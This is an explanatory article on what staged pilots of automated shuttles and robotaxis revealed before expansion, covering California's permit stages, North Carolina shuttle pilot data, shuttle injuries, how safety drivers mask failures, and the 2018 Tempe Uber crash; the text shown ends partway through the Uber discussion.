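# What pilot deployments of automated shuttles and robotaxis revealed before scale-up, and what that means for AI agents

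## What is a staged pilot meant to find out?

Automated shuttles are small, slow buses that drive themselves along a short route. Robotaxis are cars that carry passengers around a city with no driver on board. Developers have introduced both on public roads in stages. They start with a pilot, a limited deployment in real conditions, to learn whether a system is ready for wider use. Then they add vehicles, streets and hours, and remove human supervision. A stage gate is the decision, along with its criteria, that lets a deployment move to the next stage. Companies that build AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software or other tools, now release many of their products in a similar way.

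Staging rests on the assumption that a small deployment will reveal, at low cost and with few people at risk, the failures that a large one would reveal later. Events in California give reason to question whether it did. In August 2026 state regulators cleared Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, to expand to the rest of the San Francisco Bay Area, to Sacramento and to Southern California as far as the Mexican border, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*. A month later the city council in San Diego, where Waymo was preparing a driverless service, called for more safeguards. By then driverless taxis had made headlines for obstructing emergency crews, as Trevellyan (2026) reported in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*. By October the state had a law to penalise companies whose vehicles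 block first responders for more than 30 minutes. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the fines at up to $10,000.

Robotaxis had been on San Francisco's streets for years by then. The early fleets may have already blocked fire engines, and either nobody recorded it or nobody acted on it. Or the problem may have been one that could appear only with a larger fleet. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so it matters which one is true for each kind of failure.

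### How an automated vehicle drives

The driving software does three jobs many times a second. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a picture of what is around the vehicle, such as a cyclist, a parked van or a red light. Prediction estimates where moving objects will be in a few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, which the steering and brakes carry out. Errors in one step affect the next, so if perception classifies a fire hose as a shadow, planning will route the vehicle over it even when planning itself is working correctly.

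No current system does this everywhere. Each is built for particular roads, speeds, hours and weather, which make up its operational design domain. These domains can differ widely between companies in the same city. In February 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission let Waymo carry passengers with a safety driver in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties at any hour and at up to 65 miles per hour. It limited Cruise, then owned by General Motors, to selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. Neither company could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain (CPUC, 2022).

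When a vehicle leaves its domain, or a part fails, it has to reach a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A stop that protects the passengers may still hold up an ambulance behind them. The rules have a separate term, vehicle immobilization, for when a driverless car stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it. Before that happens, the car can request remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere provide information or a new goal but do not steer.

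SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5:

- At Level 0 a person does all the driving, with at most warnings or momentary help.
- At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed.
- At Level 2 it controls both, and the person watches the road throughout.
- At Level 3 it does the whole driving task but may call on the person in the seat to take over.
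- At Level 4 it must also bring itself to a minimal risk condition, without help, within its operational design domain.
- At Level 5 it can do this wherever a human could drive.

Level 2 and Level 4 differ in who has to notice that something is going wrong. A Level 2 car is designed to rely on the driver for this, so it remains Level 2 even if it drives for an hour without a correction. A Level 4 prototype being tested often has a safety driver, who watches the system and takes over when needed. Shuttle projects usually call this person a safety operator or attendant. Under the California DMV rules, that person's presence does not change the vehicle's legal status, which depends on what the vehicle can do or what its makers intend it to do.

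That is sensible enough in law, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a smooth trip with a safety driver on board shows what the software and the human can do together. The human may have corrected a fault before it did any harm, which is known as masking, and the trip then looks much like one on which nothing went wrong.

### California's permits, step by step

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated vehicle may be on the road, and the CPUC decides whether it may carry passengers as a service. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision by a CPUC commissioner, dates the DMV's role to 2014, when the state legislature charged it with regulating these vehicles. The CPUC authorised passenger pilots in 2018 and fare-charging service in 2020, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

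Before testing on public roads, a developer must test its vehicle under controlled conditions that simulate, as closely as practicable, each domain where the vehicle is meant to drive. The developer itself must reasonably determine that the vehicle is safe to operate in those domains.

The next stage is the Drivered Testing Permit, which requires a trained employee or contractor to sit in the driver's seat, ready to take control at once. The company must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages. Members of the public may ride, but only for free.

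A company needs a Driverless Testing Permit to test without a safety driver. For an ordinary car, it must first drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a safety driver, throughout the intended domain. The requirement is 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles, which have a top speed above 20 and up to 25 miles per hour. These miles are the pilot's exposure, the distance over which a failure could have occurred. The company must also submit its record of system failures, collisions and hard braking, along with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It must be able to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and, within two minutes of their message, direct its cars out of an area they want cleared. The rules set a minimum exposure, but no number of failures automatically disqualifies a company, though the DMV can refuse a permit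 if it finds an unreasonable risk.

In California, deployment means operation outside a testing programme, and it requires another round of testing first. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced the current rules, gives the requirement as 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

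A company that carries passengers needs a matching CPUC permit at every step. It can get one only after a representative vehicle has operated for at least 30 days under the relevant DMV permit, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Drivered and Driverless Pilot and Phase I Deployment Programs* (2024).

| Service | DMV permit | CPUC permit | Safety driver on board | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
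| Test rides with a driver | Drivered Testing | Drivered Pilot | Yes | No |
| Test rides without a driver | Driverless Testing | Driverless Pilot | No | No |
| Commercial rides with a driver | Deployment | Drivered Deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial rides without a driver | Deployment | Driverless Deployment | No | Yes |

Strangers may not share a ride in either pilot programme. They may share one in drivered deployment, but whether they may in driverless deployment depends on the company's passenger safety plan. The commissioners also vote on each application for driverless deployment. Cruise was the first company to win that vote, in June 2022.

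Companies remain in the earlier stages shown in the table when they move on to later ones. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists Waymo under all four programmes, and a company that tests driverless cars must keep its drivered permit valid throughout. A pilot therefore often continues alongside the commercial service, so anyone who asks what it showed first needs to specify the dates, streets and permit.

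Expansion is the last step, and companies repeat it. The California DMV requires a modified permit for seven changes to driverless testing, including new areas, new types of road, different hours, a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher, and a new vehicle model. Before applying, the company must have driven 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the same mileage for a company that wants to change the operating limits of a commercial service.

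A larger fleet is not among the seven changes. For driverless testing, added vehicles appear in a separate list of updates, along with replaced licence plates and staff changes. The DMV has some control over fleet size, since it can order a company to cut its daily fleet after an incident. But growing from fifty cars to five hundred does not count as a new condition to test in, as moving into a new neighbourhood does. Treating fleet growth this way makes sense if each car fails independently, but much less sense if many can fail together.

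### Four purposes that pull apart

The California DMV defines testing as driving on public roads for the purpose of "assessing, demonstrating, and validating" what the system can do. These aims can conflict, because an assessment may produce bad results, while a company giving a demonstration already knows what it hopes people will see. A pilot may serve at least four purposes: finding faults, estimating a failure rate, training staff and winning public acceptance. Most pilots serve several at once, and a design that suits one purpose can undermine another.

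A team that wants to find faults should send its vehicles to the worst junctions, in the rain and at school closing time, and change the software after every failure. The more failures it logs, the more useful the pilot is. To estimate the failure rate, by contrast, the team needs to keep the software and the definition of failure fixed throughout, and run a mix of trips that resembles later service. Most of those miles will be uneventful, and the engineers will learn little from them.

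Reliability engineers have a formula for the fault-finding case, and it shows why the two do not mix. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, adapts it to driving as

λ(t) = α · t^(−β) · s

where λ is the rate of deaths per mile after t miles of testing, α reflects the failure rate at the start, s is the average number of deaths in a fatal failure, and β expresses how quickly repairs pay off. With β at 0.5, ten times the miles bring the rate down to about a third. With β at 0.3 they only halve it. The rate falls because engineers repair what they find, so the miles behind the curve belong to a long series of different systems, and most of those systems no longer exist. To read off the safety of the latest version is to extrapolate.

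Perrone, who runs a robotics company and wrote the paper with the help of AI tools, chose his values for illustration, but they show how sensitive the extrapolation is to β. In his example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the testing needed to get down to one death per hundred million miles from four trillion miles to about 10²¹ miles. California's 50,000-mile threshold is one two-thousandth of a hundred million miles, which is too short to measure a death rate.

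A quiet, repetitive route is good for training safety drivers, remote assistants and fire crews, who learn by meeting the same situations again and again. But while people are still learning, their behavior is a poor measure of the software. If takeovers fall from one month to the next, the software may have improved, or the safety drivers may have come to trust it more, and you can't tell which from the number of takeovers alone.

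Public acceptance is the aim that conflicts most with the others. A pilot that has to win over a city does best on an easy route, in good weather, with a friendly attendant who steps in early, and each of those choices hides failures. When the CPUC issued its first fare-charging permits in 2022, Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma called them "an important and measured step toward the commercialization and expansion of the service". The programme's four official goals are passenger safety, wider access for Californians including those with disabilities, better transport for poorer communities, and lower emissions. These are decent goals, and the CPUC collects data from the companies every quarter, but none of the goals is to find out where the vehicles fail.

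### Three questions for every failure

For each failure that appeared after an expansion, the cases below describe whether it had occurred in the preceding pilot, whether the measures used at the time recorded it, and whether anyone fixed it before the expansion.

If the failure did not occur during the pilot, the other two questions don't apply, and the outcome is *not observable at that scale*. Scale includes the pilot's places and hours as well as its miles and vehicles. If the failure occurred but did not show up in the measures, it was *present but not recorded*. If it did show up, it was either *seen and fixed* or *seen and carried forward*, depending on the answer to the last question.

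| Occurred in the pilot? | Recorded? | Fixed before expansion? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Seen and fixed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Seen and carried forward |
| Yes | No | – | Present but not recorded |
| No | – | – | Not observable at that scale |

The distinction between these outcomes matters because each suggests a different explanation for what went wrong. If a failure was carried forward, the people at the stage gate made a bad decision, since they had the information or could have had it. If a failure went unrecorded, the pilot probably measured the wrong things. If a failure was not observable, it may be nobody's mistake, and a better-run pilot of the same size would have missed it too.

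The question of recording is the easiest to overlook, because a pilot that produces a lot of data seems to have recorded everything. For years, California required companies to report disengagements, which are switches from automated to human control. The DMV has now dropped that requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The old count lumped precautionary and routine takeovers together with dangerous ones. Companies now report only takeovers that respond to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. This removes a good deal of noise, but someone at the company must decide whether each takeover was a response to a malfunction or only a precaution, and takeovers classed as precautions are left out of the monthly report.

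The DMV's new count of immobilizations has a similar gap. Suppose a driverless car stops in front of a fire station, and a remote assistant gets it moving again six minutes later. The count would leave this out because nobody had to retrieve the car or drive it away. The stop would not show up as a collision or a safety driver takeover either, since the car hit nothing and had no safety driver on board. Evidence that a failure occurred in a pilot therefore often has to come from outside the pilot's own measures, such as from fire department logs or a later investigation.

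The test's answer can depend partly on how broadly we describe a failure. Almost any pilot will have shown that "the vehicle sometimes stops where it should not", but far fewer will have shown that a fleet stops all at once when the traffic lights lose power. A broad description makes it easier to claim afterwards that the pilot gave warning, so the description has to be narrow enough that an engineer could have acted on it at the time.

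The other is where to start looking. Someone who works backwards from well-known failures will miss those that a pilot caught and fixed, because they don't recur and make news. That method would make any pilot look useless. The test therefore also has to start from what the pilots recorded and trace what happened afterwards.

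## What did automated shuttle pilots show?

Three companies supplied many of the shuttles that American cities, campuses and parks have tried since 2017. The French company EasyMile built the EZ10. Navya, also French, built the Arma and later the Autonom, and the American company Local Motors built the Olli. The vehicles are electric and often have no driver's seat or steering wheel. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* (Grandhi, Gore and Pulugurtha, 2025) reports that more than 120 pilots had taken place worldwide within about a decade.

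A shuttle of this kind follows a line that its operator has mapped in advance. It stays on the line by comparing lidar readings with a stored three-dimensional map, helped by satellite positioning and motion sensors in the wheels. It cannot steer around an obstacle, so it stops, and the attendant has to drive past manually with a controller. At every stop sign, the shuttle waits until the attendant checks the road and presses a button on a touchscreen. *CASSI Program Development* (Searcy and Good, 2025) describes these limits in its review of North Carolina's pilots.

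Golchin, Grandhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *UNC Charlotte Autonomous Shuttle Pilot Study* that shuttles like these are nominally Level 4 but often operate at Level 3. Even Level 3 may overstate their autonomy, since a person decides at each stop sign whether it is safe to go.

The shuttles also don't meet federal safety standards, so they need an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In North Carolina, NHTSA let them run only for research and demonstration, on an approved route and at no more than 12 miles per hour.

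### Trips, takeovers and lost days

North Carolina's shuttle programme is the best documented. The state's transport department started Connected Autonomous Shuttle Supporting Innovation (CASSI) in 2019 and ran four pilots, each with a single shuttle. The first, at N.C. State University in February 2020, ran for 79 of its 152 scheduled hours before the pandemic ended it. The second, at Wright Brothers National Memorial, was a joint project with the National Park Service, which also tested two Olli shuttles in Yellowstone. The last two were in 2023, in a municipal park in Cary and at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte.

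The evaluators relied mainly on the operating companies' own logs, and added rider surveys and site visits.

| Pilot | Vehicle | Trips | Passengers | Average speed | Share of scheduled hours run | Recorded disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Brothers, April–July 2021 | EZ10 | 809 | 3,380 | 5.2 mph | 73% | 620 |
| Yellowstone, June–August 2021 | Two Ollis | 2,544 | 10,057 | 3–4 mph | 72% | 478, with June missing |
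| Bond Park, Cary, March–June 2023 | Autonom | 494 | 1,718 | 5.4 mph | 86% | 179 |
| UNC Charlotte, July–December 2023 | Autonom | 825 | 565 | 6.2 mph | 85% | 267 |

The drop in the last column from 11.5 disengagements per day of operation at Wright Brothers to 2.4 at UNC Charlotte doesn't show that the technology improved, because the two pilots counted different things. *First in Flight, First in Automation* (Cregger, Mahavier and colleagues, 2022) breaks the Wright Brothers total into 82 emergency stops, 410 gentler "soft stops" and 128 "circumventions", in which the attendant drove around an obstacle by hand. At UNC Charlotte, the operator logged an event when the shuttle switched from automated to manual mode. The Wright Brothers circumventions are the closest match to that definition, and they also come to 2.4 per day.

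So the apparent improvement may come entirely from a difference in definitions. The comparison is rough, because some of the emergency stops at Wright Brothers may also have ended in manual driving, and the Charlotte route was harder. A programme adviser quoted by the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2024) called it the programme's most complex test setting so far.

The attendants' habits also affect the numbers. The Wright Brothers log lists the attendant as the cause of all 410 soft stops, and the evaluators could not tell whether this was a reporting error or the attendants were very cautious. On a site visit, they saw an attendant switch to manual mode before anything had gone wrong. Such early takeovers can hide faults or make reliable software look worse than it is.

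For UNC Charlotte, Golchin and colleagues break the disengagements down by cause. Their text gives a total of 244, but the causes add up to 267, which is also the state's figure:

- 119 happened at traffic lights, where the shuttle depended on a radio message from the signal to know whether it was green.
- 49 involved other road users, typically a nearby vehicle that the shuttle treated as an obstacle.
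- 24 came from vegetation.
- 21 came from loss of the positioning or mobile signal.
- 18 came from a blocked stop.
- The remaining 36 had smaller causes, such as other obstacles and software fault codes.

Weather accounts for only one of the 267, but the shuttle did not run in heavy rain or poor visibility, so the software had little chance to fail in those conditions. Among the interruptions to service, which were recorded separately, bad weather caused nine and equipment problems caused 43, most often because the shuttle lost its satellite signal or ran low on battery. The shuttle completed its full schedule on 56 of the 112 days it ran.

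Disengagements also slowed the shuttle by about 55 percent, according to a statistical model by Grandhi and colleagues that controlled for road layout, weather and time of day. The model estimated that a disengagement lowered the expected logarithm of speed by 0.803.

The Charlotte shuttle became more dependable during the pilot, running for 76 percent of its scheduled time in August and 96 percent in December. But it also drove itself less. The median share of time in automated mode fell from close to 95 percent in July to around 85 percent in December, when the shuttle had 43 disengagements in 15 days of service. New evening hours may explain part of this decline. A city that tracked only hours of service would have seen the improvement but not that attendants were driving more.

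*Automation in Our Parks* (Cregger, Mahavier and colleagues, 2022) attributes 90 percent of the recorded disengagements at Yellowstone to obstacles and 9 percent to a weak signal. Disengagements also varied widely by location. The shuttles first served a group of lodges and then, from mid-July, a campground, on a route with more open road. On four days of full service near the end of each period, disengagements averaged 21.3 per shuttle per day on the lodge route and 3.4 on the campground route. Four days is a small sample, but the same vehicles in the same village showed a sixfold difference between routes, which is larger than any difference between the makes in the table. At Wright Brothers, the main parking area made up less than 9 percent of the route but produced 23 percent of the disengagements. Tour buses and trailers stuck out of their bays there, and the attendants had to steer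 around them or find the owners.

Both park pilots lost a lot of service. The Wright Brothers shuttle missed all of 10 of its 64 scheduled days and part of another 8. Battery trouble caused eight suspensions, and weather caused seven. One battery fault took the shuttle out of service for more than a week while staff consulted technicians in France. In Yellowstone, both shuttles ran a full day on only 38 of the 84 days in the revised schedule. A system error erased the disengagement data for June, the first month of service, so nobody can tell whether the vehicles got better or worse after launch.

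The shuttles also didn't travel far. Multiplying trips by route length gives roughly 1,200 miles at Wright Brothers, 800 in Bond Park and 1,800 at UNC Charlotte. The total is under 4,000 miles, less than half the distance California requires of a low-speed vehicle before it can be tested without a safety driver. That was enough to expose problems that recurred every few miles, such as those at Charlotte, where an attendant took over about once every seven miles, but far too little to estimate how often a shuttle would seriously hurt someone.

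### Injuries and collisions

The first well-known collision happened in Las Vegas on November 8, 2017, the first day of a shuttle service. A Navya Arma carrying seven passengers and an attendant was driving a 0.6-mile loop downtown when a truck began backing into an alley, according to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Autonomous shuttle collision blamed on human error* reports that the shuttle detected the truck at 147.6 feet, tracked it continuously, and was programmed to stop 9.8 feet from any obstacle. *Feds* (2019), a news report on the findings, adds that the shuttle slowed and the attendant then stopped it, but the truck kept coming.

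The shuttle was in automated mode until the attendant intervened. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's manoeuvre and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the NTSB also found a contributing factor, which was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control.

Drivers reversed into shuttles at least three more times, once at N.C. State in 2020 and twice in Yellowstone in 2021. The second Yellowstone collision put one of the two Ollis out of service for the rest of the pilot. Investigators cleared the shuttle and its attendant in both Yellowstone cases. The published accounts do not give the driving mode for any of the three collisions.

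However, a finding about fault does not show whether the shuttle could have avoided the collision. A bus driver who sees a truck backing towards the bus can sound the horn or move out of the way. A shuttle that stops on its path and waits depends on the other driver noticing it. In one or both of the Yellowstone cases, the other driver may have assumed that the shuttle would stop sooner than it did, which is similar to what the NTSB had found in Las Vegas four years earlier.

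The most consequential injury happened inside a shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, on February 20, 2020. The EZ10 was travelling at 7.1 miles per hour when it stopped suddenly and a passenger slipped from her seat to the floor. Smart Columbus (2020), the city programme that ran the service, attributed the stop to a slight deviation in the steering. EasyMile said the shuttle had made an emergency stop as programmed. Neither statement specifies the driving mode, but the shuttle's own safety system triggered the emergency stop as it pulled away from a passenger stop, which suggests that it was driving itself.

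Five days later NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles, which were in ten states according to Insurance Journal (2020), or ten cities according to Searcy and Good and Smart Cities Dive (2020). According to Smart Columbus' *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)*, before carrying passengers again the operators had to fit seat belts, add signs and an audio warning about sudden stops, and give attendants more training and an alternative remote control. The main remedy was to make sudden stops less likely to hurt someone. The partners in Columbus also planned adjustments to the shuttle, but expected these only to reduce sudden stops, not eliminate them.

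Two other injuries happened while a person was driving. In June 2021 an Olli struck a pedestrian in Dunedin, Florida, while its attendant was operating it manually. Its operator, Beep, also ran the Yellowstone service, where the shuttles afterwards received extra cameras to reduce their blind spots. In December 2021 an Olli left the road in Whitby, Ontario, and hit a tree, critically injuring the attendant. Police found that it had been in manual mode.

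An assessment of the technology should include these two crashes. The shuttles needed manual driving whenever something blocked the route, and the attendant often had to drive without a driver's seat. The response to the Dunedin crash suggests that people found it hard to see out. Counting only crashes in automated mode would miss a danger that came from the automation's limits.

### Faults that came back

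The shuttle's maker, EasyMile, and at least two public agencies knew about its hard braking well before a passenger was hurt in the fall in Columbus. In August 2017, Arlington, Texas, opened the first regular public service with a low-speed automated shuttle in the United States, on a path through a park. Before it opened, an EasyMile engineer surveyed the route for anything that might cause unnecessary emergency stops, such as nearby plants and steep slopes, according to a case study by the National Academies. Attendants in Arlington logged emergency stops by hand. Trials in Minnesota in 2018 showed that blowing snow could also cause them. Seat belts became a condition of service only after the Columbus injury.

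Sudden stops continued after the suspension. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a 13-week service for older and disabled residents early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The shuttle braked hard when it lost its positioning signal or met steam from a manhole. One such stop threw a standing passenger off balance and caused minor injuries, even though the passenger was gripping a support ring. Another time, the shuttle swerved nearly 45 degrees after the attendant switched it back to automated mode, and almost threw the attendant out of the seat. According to Searcy and Good's January 2025 review, sudden stopping is still why shuttles with advertised top speeds of 15 to 25 miles per hour have a practical limit of 12.

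Trimming vegetation also worked only at the site where it was done, because the shuttle's perception had not changed. Arlington trimmed trees and grass in 2017 so that the shuttle would not mistake them for obstacles. Four years later, weeds within a foot and a half of the road were stopping the shuttle at Wright Brothers, and park staff mowed as often as every three days, a pace they said they could not keep up. Staff at Bond Park had to trim in 2023, and so did the Charlotte campus that August, after which vegetation caused fewer disengagements.

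Battery life is the clearest example of a problem that carried over from one pilot to the next, because the same agency faced it repeatedly. When North Carolina's officials visited an EasyMile project in Colorado in September 2019, their list of questions already included how hot weather and air conditioning affected battery life. Yet the original plan for the 2021 Wright Brothers pilot had no daytime charging, and staff had to add it. At Bond Park in 2023, with a different make of shuttle, they added midday charging halfway through the pilot for the same reason. The Charlotte pilot opened that July with a two-hour charging break in its schedule, but low batteries still interrupted service.

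These repairs all changed the route, the timetable or the people. In Arlington, the city placed rocks beside a lake and put up birdhouses along the path because the shuttle needed fixed objects to work out where it was. At Charlotte, the route detoured through a car park to avoid a left turn. In Orlando in 2023, attendants regularly stopped 30 feet short of the designated stops because a disengagement there could force a full system reset. Each measure made sense for a team trying to run a service next week, but they hid the vehicle's faults, or at least made them tolerable, without fixing them.

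CASSI became more reliable, delivering 52 percent of its scheduled hours in its first pilot and about 85 percent in its last two. Staff at Wright Brothers fixed a dangerous problem during the pilot. In the first week, drivers were overtaking the shuttle when it stopped at a crosswalk, so staff changed the stopping procedure there and put out cones and signs. But reliability did not improve everywhere. Orlando lost nearly a third of its scheduled hours in 2023, partly to weather and weak batteries.

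Later pilots might have learned faster if more data had been available. The black boxes in Arlington's shuttles recorded software errors that EasyMile could read, but the city never received them. Zhong and colleagues had to rely on attendants' observations because the manufacturer refused to release its operating data. Public agencies published final reports, and North Carolina's officials consulted other projects before starting their own. But the agencies could share mostly symptoms, such as stops in the rain, and little about what in the software had caused them.

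Searcy and Good conclude that the technology is "not ready to be mainstreamed or scaled" and that the shuttles need an attendant. They also note that no US agency had turned these vehicles into a sustained transit service. The shuttle at Charlotte averaged less than one passenger per trip and saved no time compared with other ways of crossing the campus.

The pilots did part of what a stage gate needs, since they produced evidence of faults and North Carolina declined to expand. The faults had recurred from one pilot to the next but did not spread to a large fleet. That limited the harm, but dozens of places paid to learn much the same thing.

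### What happened to the makers and the programmes

North Carolina first hoped to use Local Motors' Olli shuttles, but by late 2019 the company had not built the two it had informally promised. Local Motors closed in January 2022, a month after the crash in Whitby. In October 2022, after technical problems and long delays at Bond Park, the state ended its contract with EasyMile and turned to Beep and the Navya Autonom. Navya went into receivership in early 2023 and passed to new owners that spring, while its shuttle was carrying passengers in Cary.

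One of the two main proposals for what should come next is to make the road simpler. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Future automated shuttle deployments should incorporate route design features* (2025) draws on CASSI to recommend dedicated lanes and less complex surroundings. Slow shuttles would probably meet fewer conflicts that way, but Orlando's experience suggests that a dedicated lane isn't always enough. Its shuttles ran in a dedicated bus lane, and service still stopped whenever parked cars or construction blocked the lane for long, because the vehicles could not go around.

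The other option is to replace the vehicle. North Carolina now plans to test automated driving systems in ordinary vans and full-size buses, which it expects to fit more easily into existing transit. Jacksonville, Florida, did this when it opened a downtown service with electric Ford vans in June 2025. A conventional van gives the person on board a proper seat, a steering wheel and a clear view, which should make manual driving safer than it was in the Olli. Changing the vehicle does not by itself make the software less dependent on that person, and Jacksonville's service also opened with attendants on board.

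## What did safety drivers hide?

The shuttles needed so much help that they were clearly unfinished. A robotaxi with a safety driver is harder to judge because it can drive for hours on its own, and when the driver does step in, the passengers may notice only light braking.

### The arithmetic of masking

During a supervised pilot, a software mistake leads to a crash only if the safety driver also fails to correct it. The crash rate that anyone sees is therefore

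v = r · m

where r is the rate at which the software would crash on its own and m is the share of those failures that the driver misses.

Suppose the software alone would crash once every 10,000 miles. With a safety driver who prevents 95 percent of those crashes, the system would crash once every 200,000 miles and look twenty times safer than it is. Over the 50,000 miles that California requires before driverless testing, the software would make an average of five mistakes that would cause a crash without the driver. The driver would reduce the expected number of crashes to 0.25, giving the company a 78 percent chance of finishing without any.

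To estimate the software's failure rate from crashes, the company needs to know m, the share of failures its drivers catch. A small error in m can cause a large error in the estimate. If the company assumes its drivers catch 95 percent of failures when they really catch 99, it will underestimate the software's failure rate by a factor of five.

The formula also treats all failures alike. A driver has time to correct a car that drifts slowly out of its lane, but may have none when it swerves. The crashes that still happen are therefore a skewed sample of the software's errors.

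Even with safety drivers, there are sometimes enough crashes for a regulator to notice. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating the robotaxi developer Avride over 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. Avride said that incidents per mile had steadily fallen, and in August it recalled the software on 223 vehicles. Attentive drivers can often prevent crashes like these, so without the monitors there would probably have been more than 16.

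### Better software, less attentive drivers

The share of failures that a driver misses also changes as the software improves. At an average of 25 miles per hour, software that fails every 100 miles fails once every four hours. If it fails every 10,000 miles, the driver goes 400 hours, or ten working weeks, between failures and has little reason to stay alert.

Psychologists call the result automation complacency: people monitor an automated system poorly, typically because it rarely fails. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites experiments that found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring and in air traffic control, and investigations that found it in aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. The NTSB says research on monitoring automation for failures consistently shows that "humans are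 very poor at this task".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software improves tenfold, from one failure per 1,000 miles to one per 10,000, while the share of failures that safety drivers miss rises from 5 to 20 percent. The pilot's crash rate would fall only from one per 20,000 miles to one per 50,000. If the share rose to half instead, the crash rate would not fall at all.

Inattentive safety drivers prevent fewer crashes, so they hide fewer of the system's failures. The company with the most alert drivers has the safest pilot, but it should also expect the largest increase in crashes when it removes them.

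### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The car was traveling at about 45 miles per hour when its sensors first detected her, and its recorded data show how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
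|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches back and forth between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It sees a bicycle fully in its path, recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
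| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver starts to steer, at 39 miles per hour |

The sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds as she walked steadily across the road. But every time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects, and predicted that each would stay put or travel along the neighbouring lane. Uber had also not programmed it to predict that pedestrians away from a crosswalk might cross.

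The software did not brake because Uber had limited what it could do in an emergency. Uber allowed it to brake at most about three quarters as hard as the car could on that road. If avoiding a collision required harder braking, the software waited one second to check that the hazard was real and to let the driver act, but it did not alert the driver when that second began. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber told investigators it had worried about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres.

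Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided hitting her in 17, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour.

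That left the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact. The last glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five seconds. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident.

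The safety driver had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times, and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash.

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced the impact. The same software fault would then have led to one more takeover on a test route, and only the woman and the driver might have considered it significant.

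Uber's earlier crashes did not reveal the fault. From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and had not hit a pedestrian in any of them. In 33, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. In two, a passer-by vandalised the car. In the other two, one Uber car hit a bent bollard, and another, whose safety driver had swerved to avoid oncoming traffic, hit a parked car.

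Yet Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber's training used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers. The company knew about the hazard and relied on its drivers to handle it, so this failure fits "seen and carried forward" better than "present but not recorded".

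Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat ready to take over, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person and fitted a tablet that made note-taking simpler, which let it put more test cars on the road. The remaining driver had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet, and no colleague was there to notice if the driver used a phone.

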